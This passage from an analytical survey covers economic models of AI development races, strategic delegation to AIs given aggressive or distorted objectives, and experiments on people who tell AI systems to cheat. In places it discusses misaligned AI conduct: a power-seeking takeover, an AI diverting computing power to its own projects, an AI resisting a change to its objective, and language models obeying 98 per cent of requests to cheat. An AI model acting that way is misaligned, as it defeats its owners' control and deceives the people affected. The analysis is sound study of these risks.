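Enmity between teams and a larger number of teams both raise the risk in this model. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners, because it would seldom win otherwise. A strong team can't be much more careful when weaker ones are cutting corners. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team that knows its capability is x chooses a safety level of x/2, so even the strongest possible team (x = 1) chooses only 0.5, the same as a team that doesn't know its capability.

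When everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leader's safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. For example, if the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The runner-up could win only by choosing a safety below 0.3. It gains nothing by doing so, because it values a 30 per cent chance of its own success the same as a 60 per cent chance of the leader's success, which it values half as much as its own.

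Extra teams can reduce the risk. If capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability, the winner is less likely to be a weak team that skimped on precautions when more teams compete. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

### Whether a greater danger slows the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are more careful when the possible disaster is worse, but this is hard to see because the model fixes the value of a disaster at 0. Suppose a team gains 10 from winning, gains nothing from a rival's success and loses D in a disaster. On the model's scale, its enmity is 10/(10 + D). If D is 0, enmity is 1, and two ignorant teams run a 50 per cent risk. If D is 10, enmity is 0.5 and they take full precautions.

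*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion for its two rivals, who both lose D if a deployment fails. The leader spends I and wins the whole prize V if it succeeds, which happens with probability π. Its expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, while the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The expected loss (1 − π)D is the same for both, so leading is better whenever V > I/π, however large D is.

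With the earlier figures of I = 1, π = 0.9 and D = 10, deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 2.2, but a rival prefers leading to following if the prize is above 1.1. At a prize of 1.5, the leader expects to lose 0.65 and the follower expects to lose 1, so both want to lead. The paper calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If D rises to 100, deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 12.2, but the rivals still race at any prize above 1.1.

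A rival who thinks its own AI is safer has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 90 per cent and the other developer's at 85 per cent, then with D = 10 it prefers to deploy first once the prize exceeds 0.56. With D = 20, it would deploy first even if there were no prize.

The cancellation depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that the other side deploys immediately while the follower waits. If neither deployed, both would lose nothing, which is better than losing 0.65. The paper defends this assumption on the grounds that it describes a race already under way, where each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. It contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can still choose whether to start racing, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

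The result is also about the size of the disaster, not its likelihood. A failed AI wins no prize, so if π falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the threshold for racing rises from 1.1 to 2. Even in this model, rivals hold back somewhat more if they think the AI will probably fail.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. One unit of progress raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β.

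Consider two firms that start level with each other and with safety research. They can race at full speed, or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. If the danger λ is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research, and firms discount future profits at rate r, the values of pacing and racing are

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β)), and racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ),

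measured in units of current profit. Pacing is at least as good for both when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Below that level, racing is the outcome, because either firm could leave a pacing agreement and do better by racing. Above (1 − g)α, racing by both firms at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

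With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the two levels are 0.5 and 1:

| Danger λ | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Either |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | Pacing |

In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve that alone. If each expects the other to race, both do. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. Even where pacing is an equilibrium, firms may not start doing it. If safety research is already far behind, waiting for it to catch up means a long period of danger and lost growth, so the leader keeps racing.

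In an earlier model by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can't start again. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. If the firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition.

The models differ on whether holding back makes anyone safer. In *Strategic Preemption*, it makes no difference, because the other side deploys an equally dangerous AI anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the firm in front, so a leader reduces it by slowing down, and its rival may respond by slowing down too. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic for a company with a clear lead that rivals can observe, while the assumption in *Strategic Preemption* fits the last weeks before a deployment that nobody expects to prevent.

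### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides the pressure to race into three parts. In the paper's model, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all three. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

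In Gan's main example, one more month of delay reduces a laboratory's expected payoff by about 0.25 per cent because the payoff comes later, and by another 2.5 per cent because its odds of winning fall. The delay makes only the laboratory's own AI safer, and that AI accounts for a third of the danger. The laboratory therefore accepts the delay only if the same delay at all three laboratories would reduce the total danger by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which for small risks is close to the probability of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three laboratories, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points. Of the 8.3 points, discounting accounts for 0.25, the externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

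The next table gives the results with each of the last two forces removed. The 37 months follow from Gan's equations.

| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger that its own research adds | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize no longer rewards speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all | 69 months | 6% |

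Removing the contest before the externality closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it after the externality closes 39 per cent, for an average of 65 per cent. The average falls to 44 per cent if racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore calculates how strongly the prize would have to reward speed to make companies race that hard, given its other assumptions, but it doesn't show that the prize drives real companies.

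One result suggests that a race is hard to make safe without slowing it. If every laboratory had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, because each laboratory would also raise the share it spends on research from 50 to 75 per cent.

### What rivals know about each other

Information makes the race more dangerous in the older model of Armstrong and colleagues but safer in Fudenberg and Koh's. Teams in the older model choose their level of safety only once, so information can only show them how close the race is. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose continually, so they can use information to respond when a rival speeds up, and the threat of that response deters firms from speeding up in the first place.

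Fudenberg and Koh test this by hiding each firm's progress until it deploys the result. With λ = 0.9 in the example above, pacing continues only if progress stays hidden for less than about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a firm's own progress at full speed would multiply its profit by 3.4. If progress stays hidden for longer, a firm gains more from secretly working at full speed than it loses when its rival finds out and starts racing.

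*Strategic Preemption* suggests that both effects can occur in the same race. Early on, reliable monitoring calms both sides, because each can see that the other is years from finishing. Near the end, a country that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe AI in desperation.

### How people race in a laboratory, and how one company reasons

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending with each extra round. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk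 was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The rival's last move mattered more. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 per cent of the time.

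The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 26 per cent. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out each player's first move. After the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the same estimates imply that each step ahead raised the odds by about 19 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

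The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show whether a shared disaster would deter people. It does suggest that people copy a rival's recklessness, which would make a race hard to stop once it had started.

Companies also watch their rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous AI. According to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

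The leader behaves much like this in Armstrong and colleagues' model when all competitors know each other's capabilities, because a bigger lead lets it take more safety precautions. The reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every company adopted the same condition, equally capable companies would never pause, even where Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that all of them would gain from slowing down together.

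### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not in any country's interest, including that of the likely winner. AGI means AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The paper attributes four assumptions to those who favour racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that some rival is racing or soon will be.

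They write that, under these assumptions, racing looks like a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing.

They reply that this leaves out most of the danger. The following table adds that danger, using invented numbers. In the middle column, each country loses 2 if one of them races and 3 if both do. In the last column, each loses 2 if one races and 5 if both do.

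| What countries A and B do | A's payoff without the danger | With moderate danger | With severe danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Only B races | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 | −3 |

When the danger is moderate, A should race only if B does, and when it is severe, A should not race at all. But if a second racer added nothing to the danger, A would always gain 2 by joining a race that B had already started, however great the danger. This is the same cancellation as in *Strategic Preemption*, and it applies only when B is certain to race.

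Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible. If the danger is moderate, and A and B are rivals, A should race if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. At 60 per cent, racing is worth 0.2 to A and holding back is worth 0. But A's decision may influence B's. If A's racing would raise the chance that B races from 60 to 90 per cent, racing is worth −0.7 to A, so A should hold back.

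In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent AI, in which case coming second would be less terrible than racers fear. They add that the United States might start a race and lose it, or cause a war because each side fears the other is about to pull ahead. In their view, China does not yet appear set on a race to superintelligence.

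Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fairly report two replies from supporters of racing. The first is that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so there are benefits to building it sooner. The second is that safety researchers may need very capable AI to study and to help with their work, so slowing the race would slow them down too. The second reply is serious if true, because it removes much of the benefit of waiting.

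The case against racing is convincing for a country that can still influence its rival and would suffer much of the damage. It is less convincing for a company, which bears little of the harm and whose managers may gain from a race that leaves their country worse off.

### From haste to power-seeking

None of these models includes an AI with goals. Armstrong and colleagues assume that skipping precautions makes an AI disaster more likely, but that disaster could be a power grid failing because nobody tested its software. To conclude that races produce power-seeking AI, one must also assume either that neglecting safety leads to power-seeking or that more acquisitive systems win races.

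Some race theorists assume the first claim. Gan interprets the danger in his model as misalignment, and assumes that more capable AI is more likely to pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. Only the first, a takeover by misaligned AGI that seeks power because power is useful for most goals, requires an AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes. The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a gradual breakdown of society, and a slow transfer of power to AI systems that do what people ask. A race could therefore end in disaster even if nobody built a power-seeking AI.

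The effect of a race depends on how hard power-seeking is to remove once it appears. Carlsmith thinks developers might train it away fairly easily if they tried. In Gan's main example, a week's delay reduces a racing laboratory's expected payoff by about 0.6 per cent. If a week of extra training would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, even a racing laboratory should do it. If the training took a month, the laboratory would lose 2.75 per cent and would skip it. Three laboratories that all took the month together would each lose only 0.25 per cent and would remove three times as much danger. If no amount of training worked, a slower pace would help only if people used the time to find another solution or decided not to deploy. So a race is most likely to produce power-seeking AI when a remedy exists but takes long enough that a laboratory using it would fall behind.

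In this case, controllers would tolerate power-seeking. The second claim would give them a reason to want it, but the race models don't support that claim, because the rivals in them differ in capability, safety and speed but never in how acquisitive their AI is. An AI with an open-ended order to gather money and chips might help its laboratory win by finding investors and suppliers that a more limited system would miss. But it might also keep computing power for its own projects, as the agents in Pinter's model do, so the laboratory would gain only if the AI brought in more than it diverted.

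## Building an AI more aggressive than its owner

An owner can gain from an AI that is greedier than the owner is, because rivals may back down when they know they face a greedy opponent. Strategic delegation means giving an agent a goal different from one's own to change how rivals behave. Unlike the race models, strategic delegation gives even an owner who cares only about profit a possible reason to want an acquisitive AI.

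The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about commitment in 1956 and 1960. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* illustrates it with a player who commits to a strategy by giving an agent an irreversible instruction to play it. For example, a house buyer might send a lawyer who has no authority to pay more than $300,000. The seller can't persuade the lawyer to pay $320,000, and may settle for less than the buyer would have paid in person. In the 1980s, John Vickers and Steven Sklivas were among the economists who applied the idea to firms, whose owners choose what to reward their managers for.

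### Two sellers and their AIs

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two competing firms. Each owner first decides how much weight the manager should give to profit and to revenue. The managers then learn each other's instructions and choose how much to produce. The mathematics is the same if the managers are AIs.

Suppose both firms sell the same product, the price is 60 minus their total output, and each unit costs 30 to make. If the rival produces q′, an AI that maximises profit chooses its own output q to maximise (60 − q − q′ − 30)q, so it produces 15 − q′/2. Two such AIs produce 10 each, so the price is 40 and each firm earns (40 − 30) × 10 = 100.

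One owner now tells its AI to maximise 80 per cent profit plus 20 per cent revenue. Revenue ignores costs, so this AI counts only 80 per cent of them and behaves as if a unit cost 24 instead of 30. It produces 18 − q′/2, where q′ is the rival's output. The rival's AI has this information and still maximises profit. The aggressive AI produces 14 units and the rival's produces 8, which sets the price at 38. Each unit earns a profit of 8, so the aggressive firm makes 8 × 14 = 112 and its rival makes 8 × 8 = 64.

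The aggressive firm gains only because its rival produces less. If the rival kept producing 10, the aggressive AI would produce 13, the price would be 37, and its owner would earn 91, which is less than 100.

The rival's owner can give the same instruction. Both AIs then produce 12, the price falls to 36, and each firm earns 72.

| Owner's profit | Rival's AI maximises profit | Rival's AI is aggressive |
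|---|---|---|
| **Own AI maximises profit** | 100 | 64 |
| **Own AI is aggressive** | 112 | 72 |

Each owner earns more with an aggressive AI whatever the rival does, so both build one, and each earns 28 less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the owners, who together lose 56, but their customers gain 88 in total because they buy 24 units at a price of 36 instead of 20 at 40.

Fershtman and Judd's formula gives 80/20 as the equilibrium for these numbers. If the rival uses these weights, an owner can't earn more than 72 with any others. If a unit cost 10 instead of 30, each owner would tell its AI to maximise revenue alone. With more competitors, each one has less influence on the rest, and Fershtman and Judd prove that the weight on revenue approaches zero as their number grows. In this example, it would be about 9 per cent with ten firms and 1 per cent with a hundred.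 A monopolist has no rivals to influence, so it would tell its AI to maximise profit alone.

An owner can protect itself by ordering its AI to produce exactly 10 whatever happens. The rival then gains nothing from aggression, because it can't make this AI retreat. But Fershtman and Judd point out that owners who are uncertain about demand or costs won't want such a rigid order, since they employ a manager to respond to conditions they can't see themselves. An owner who relies on an AI's judgement has the same difficulty, because the AI must be free to adapt, and that freedom lets an aggressive rival make it retreat.

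### When a milder AI earns more

The result reverses if firms compete by setting prices for somewhat different products. Suppose each firm sells 80 − 3p + 2p′ units, where p is its own price and p′ is its rival's, and each unit costs 20 to supply. Two profit-maximising AIs each charge 35 and earn 675. When one firm raises its price, some of its customers move to the other, which can then raise its price too. Each owner therefore wants its AI to be known for charging high prices.

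With these numbers, under Fershtman and Judd's formula, each owner rewards its AI for 120 per cent of profit minus 20 per cent of revenue. This AI treats a unit as if it cost 24, and so charges more. If only one owner uses it, that owner earns 686 and the rival earns 744. If both do, they charge 38 and earn 756 each. An owner earns more with this milder AI whatever the rival does, and this time both owners gain while customers pay more. An AI with the 80/20 instruction would earn its owner only 641 against a profit-maximiser, because the rival would cut its price in response.

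An owner wants an aggressive AI when rivals respond to aggression by retreating, and a mild one when they respond with aggression of their own. Fershtman and Judd note that two competing owners may want opposite distortions if one firm sets a price and the other fixes a quantity. The same company might want an aggressive AI to decide how many factories to build and a mild one to set prices.

### Why some distortion almost always helps

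These examples use particular demand curves, but the principle is much more general. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's objective, some amount of that distortion benefits the player. Each way of distorting the objective adds a term whose strength and sign depend on a single number, with zero meaning no distortion. For instance, the term might be the rival's payoff multiplied by that number, which makes the player altruistic if the number is positive and spiteful if it is negative.

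In the proof, a slight distortion affects the player in two ways. It moves the player a little away from its best choice, which barely lowers its payoff because payoffs are nearly flat around that choice. It also changes the rival's behaviour, which usually affects the player much more. In the first duopoly, suppose an owner gives revenue a weight of 1 per cent. The owner would lose about 0.02 if the rival didn't react, but the rival cuts its output from 10 to 9.9, so the owner gains 0.98.

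The theorem covers one player changing its objective while the other's stays the same, so it doesn't show that both can gain. It also doesn't specify which change would help. In games where a little spite helps a player, a little altruism will usually hurt, and in other games the reverse is true. The theorem assumes that players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as output levels, so a choice between invading and not invading needs a separate analysis. The theorem is good evidence that owners can gain from AIs whose goals differ from their own, but it doesn't support making those goals greedier more than it supports other changes.

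A distorted belief can have the same effect as a distorted goal. In one of their examples, players who overestimate the return on their own actions do better than players who judge it correctly. An AI that wanted only profit but believed each unit cost 24 to make would produce exactly as much as the 80/20 AI.

Heifetz and colleagues focus mainly on evolution. They show that if players with higher payoffs multiply, or if others imitate them more often, the population will not settle on players who maximise only their own payoffs. If firms copied whichever AI systems earned the most, distorted objectives could spread even if no owner knew about strategic delegation.

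### What rivals must know

Giving the AI an aggressive objective is a mistake if the rival doesn't know about it, because the rival still produces 10 and the owner earns 91 instead of 100.

Announcing the objective isn't enough if the owner can secretly change it afterwards. Suppose the rival believes the announcement and cuts its output to 8. The owner can then earn more by switching its AI back to maximising profit. The AI produces 11, the price is 41, and the owner earns 121 instead of 112. A rival that expects this has no reason to cut its output so far.

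Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, examines whether a contract that outsiders can't see can commit an agent. He argues that it can't if everybody knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. But he thinks these conditions typically don't hold. Terms that a principal adopts only to motivate the agent or to share risk may then also commit the agent in its dealings with others. For example, a firm might reward its AI for revenue because revenue is easier to measure than profit. Rivals who knew that this practice was common could expect an aggressive AI without seeing its instructions.

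Secret changes to a contract don't always remove its commitment effect either. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies contracts that principals announce publicly but can renegotiate secretly with agents who have private information. It finds that whether the announcement still works as a commitment depends on how the agents' actions affect each other and how directly rivals' actions affect each principal.

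A distorted objective may benefit the owner even if the rival doesn't always learn of it, at least if the distortion is mild. Suppose the rival learns the AI's objective with some probability and otherwise assumes that it maximises profit, and that the AI can tell whether the rival has learned it. The 80/20 objective then pays if the rival finds out more than 43 per cent of the time, since the owner gains 12 when it does and loses 9 when it doesn't. With a weight of 1 per cent on revenue, the rival needs to find out only about 2 per cent of the time. Heifetz and colleagues likewise give an example in which distorted objectives survive although players observe them with some error. In several other models they cite, nobody can observe objectives, and the undistorted objective is stable.

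### Whether an AI's objective is easier to check than a manager's contract

Fershtman and Judd assume that owners rarely change their managers' contracts, so rivals eventually learn the managers' incentives from repeated dealings. But a firm can change an AI's written instructions in seconds without anyone outside the firm noticing. The instructions don't fully determine the AI's behaviour, which also depends on its training, and nobody can reliably read a large neural network's goals from its parameters. Even a rival that tests the AI can't be sure that the firm will deploy the same version.

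Some things are easier to check with an AI than with a human manager, however. A manager may have been privately promised a bonus, whereas an auditor with full access could confirm that a firm is running the model and instructions it disclosed. If many firms use the same commercial model, a rival can also run its own copy thousands of times to see how it bargains. Fershtman and Judd mention that owners can hire people with a reputation for aggression instead of writing aggressive contracts. A widely used model could acquire such a reputation.

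By default, an AI's objective is probably harder to verify than a senior manager's contract. But an owner who gains from an aggressive AI wants rivals to know that it is aggressive, so the owner has a reason to pay for verification. The audit would have to cover the AI's objective when inspected and any later changes to it.

Rivals have little reason to believe an AI is committed to its objective if the owner can change that objective at any time. Making the objective permanent makes the commitment credible, but it removes one of the owner's main protections against an AI that turns out to be dangerous. A house buyer who sends a lawyer with fixed instructions takes a smaller risk, because the worst that can happen is losing the house.

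### Delegation games and goals that help both owners

In the duopoly, each owner chooses an AI to gain at the other's expense. Owners may also do badly when each has an obedient AI that shares its owner's goals. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which principals leave every decision to agents, and each principal and agent has preferences over the outcomes. It distinguishes failures of control, where an agent doesn't act as its principal would like, from failures of cooperation, where the agents work badly together.

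In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both choose the motorway, congestion reduces its value to 3 for each car, and if both choose the beach road, they get nothing. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. They would average 4 if they split up. If the passengers have the same preferences as their cars, this is purely a failure of cooperation.

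Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment by how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. By that measure, the 80/20 AI is partly misaligned with an owner who wants only profit. But the owner chose the AI's objective, so the AI has the goals its owner wants it to have. Sourbut and colleagues do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents, which is the central question in strategic delegation.

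Owners can escape the duopoly's dilemma if each can make their instructions depend on the other's. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) describes how two players in a prisoner's dilemma can each tell their representative to cooperate if the other representative has the same instruction, and to defect otherwise. In the duopoly, both owners could tell their AIs to maximise profit if the rival's AI has this same instruction, and to use the 80/20 objective otherwise. Both would then earn 100, and an owner who gave any other instruction could earn at most 72. They could also use such instructions to fix output at 7.5 each, which would raise the price to 45 and earn them 112.5 each. This would hurt customers, and competition authorities would probably call it collusion.

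Such an agreement is harder to reach when the owners don't know what would happen without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each country's parliament appoints a representative, who can either send the army to claim the desert or only defend the country's existing territory. If both send their armies, the result is a devastating war. Neither parliament can predict what the representatives will do, so the two can't easily agree on a compromise that both prefer to leaving the choice to the representatives.

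Oesterheld and Conitzer propose changing what the representatives care about. Both parliaments tell their representatives to leave the army at home, send only a political leader to make any claim, and treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same choice as before and should make it in the same way, but if both claim the desert, the result is a harmless quarrel instead of a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement because neither country is worse off, whatever would have happened otherwise.

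Sometimes one owner can achieve this alone. In another of their examples, one robot can steal from a shared resource, so the other robot's owner has that robot guard the resource, which slows both robots down. The first owner gains by committing its robot not to steal, because the guarding then becomes unnecessary. The owner also has to adjust the robot's other goals so that the change doesn't affect which project the two robots work on.

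*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between players. It uses a version of Chicken in which each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. An AI that always dares is a good choice for its owner if the rival learns this in time to swerve, but if both owners build one, each gets −9.

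In this version, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The players agree to let a symbolic game of daring and swerving determine their real actions and payments. For example, if only the first player dares in the symbolic game, the second concedes in the real one and receives 3 from the first, so they end up with 5 and 3.

| Result of daring and swerving | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
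|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first player dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second player dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as before. The agreement therefore doesn't discourage an owner from building an AI that always dares, but it makes a collision much less harmful.

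All these agreements require instructions that the players can see and can't secretly change. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the representatives have no conflicting interests of their own, which rules out an AI that seeks power for itself. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if players can also make contracts with outsiders, an improvement exists in essentially every game except constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Two rivals who care only about their share of the world's wealth are playing a constant-sum game, so these agreements can't help them.

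### What separates market aggression from dominance

In the duopoly, the aggressive AI sells more of a product at a lower price. This market aggression is not the same as seeking dominance. The AI doesn't threaten or deceive anybody, and its owner wants only limited aggression. The table shows what happens as the owner puts more weight on revenue while the rival's AI maximises profit.

| Weight on revenue | Own output | Rival's output | Owner's profit | Rival's profit |
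|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 15 | 7.5 | 112.5 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 20 | 5 | 100 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 2.5 | 62.5 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that pursues only revenue takes the whole market and earns its owner nothing. An owner who wants profit does best at 25 per cent. An owner with positional preferences, who wants to be as far ahead of the rival as possible, would choose 50 per cent, where the lead is 75. This owner gives up all the extra profit from aggression in order to hurt the rival more.

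Taking the whole market could still be profitable if it drove the rival out for good, because the owner could then tell the AI to maximise profit and earn 225 in every later period. This works only if the rival cannot return when the price rises and the law does not prevent the strategy. The owner must also be able to change the AI's objective once the rival has left, and an AI that valued market share for its own sake might resist that change.

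The argument needs further assumptions to apply to political or military power as well as markets. Opponents would have to retreat when they saw an aggressive AI, but a government that feels threatened may arm itself or strike first. The owner would also have to receive the gains. Fershtman and Judd assume that the firm's owner keeps all the profit left after paying the manager just enough to accept the job, but the power-accumulating AI in Gans's model keeps everything it takes.

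Finally, the owner would need a reason to want an AI that seeks power in general. In strategic delegation, the best distortion depends on the contest, and what is best in one may be harmful in another. An AI with a fixed drive to get ahead of rivals would earn its owner more in the first duopoly and less in the second. The owner would do better to set the AI's aggression separately for each market, as long as rivals believed the setting.

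## What AI systems do when told to make money or win

A language model follows instructions in words and has to interpret what "make as much money as you can" permits, whereas the AIs in the duopoly followed a formula exactly. Researchers have studied how people phrase such requests, what the models do in response, and in a few cases how much money this makes.

Suppose an AI that runs a shop refuses to pay a refund it owes a customer. It has broken a rule and kept the money, but the shop's owner doesn't gain if the customer then stops buying or complains to a regulator. Showing that cheating is profitable therefore requires separate evidence, though press reports tend to treat the broken rule as proof.

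### People who ask for profit

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied the people who instruct AI systems. Each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen and, for each roll, earned as many cents as the number they reported. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple program. Of those who delegated, some wrote a rule for each possible roll, some chose example data to train the program, and some turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

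About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote rules, 50 per cent of those who chose training data, and 15 per cent of those who used the dial. A second study, of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, found nearly the same pattern. This is probably because a rule such as "if the roll is 2, report 6" forces a person to spell out the lie, while the dial lets them ask for money without specifying the false report.

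The program was designed to cheat, so this part of the work shows what people do when they can set a profit goal, but not how an AI would interpret one. The true rolls added up to 35 cents, and the program altered them until they reached the total set on the dial, which could be as high as 60 cents. Payment depended only on the reported numbers, so cheating could earn people up to 25 cents more, an increase of 71 per cent.

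In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for human agents and for language models. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked the models for no more of it than they asked of other people. But the models were much more likely than the human agents to comply. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests across this task and a similar one about taxes, even though refusing cost them money. When people asked for honesty, the models overwhelmingly complied.

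A dishonest user profits from that obedience. If a human agent cheats fully 40 per cent of the time and otherwise reports the truth, the user can expect 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 35 = 45 cents. With a model that complies 98 per cent of the time, the user can expect 59.5 cents.

In the tax task, 35 per cent of the income people declared went to the Red Cross, so they kept more money by declaring less. The models carried out about 60 per cent of the requests to declare no income, perhaps because tax fraud is a more familiar wrong than misreporting dice rolls.

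Köbis and colleagues reduced the cheating most effectively by ending the user's message with a sentence that forbade false reports of the die rolls. A general reminder about fairness did much less for the newer models. This helps an owner who wants an honest AI, but an owner who wants to cheat has no reason to add the sentence. In a supplementary study, people who chose an agent after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If customers choose commercial AI systems in the same way, dishonest systems could spread without anyone telling them to cheat.

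Delegation alone seems to have less effect. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports similar payoffs when players could secretly delegate their decisions to a language model (0.71 on an index) and when everyone knew they were dealing with a person (0.69). People also treated the model about as generously whether its user had chosen to delegate or the model had taken over at random.

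### Language models trained to win an audience

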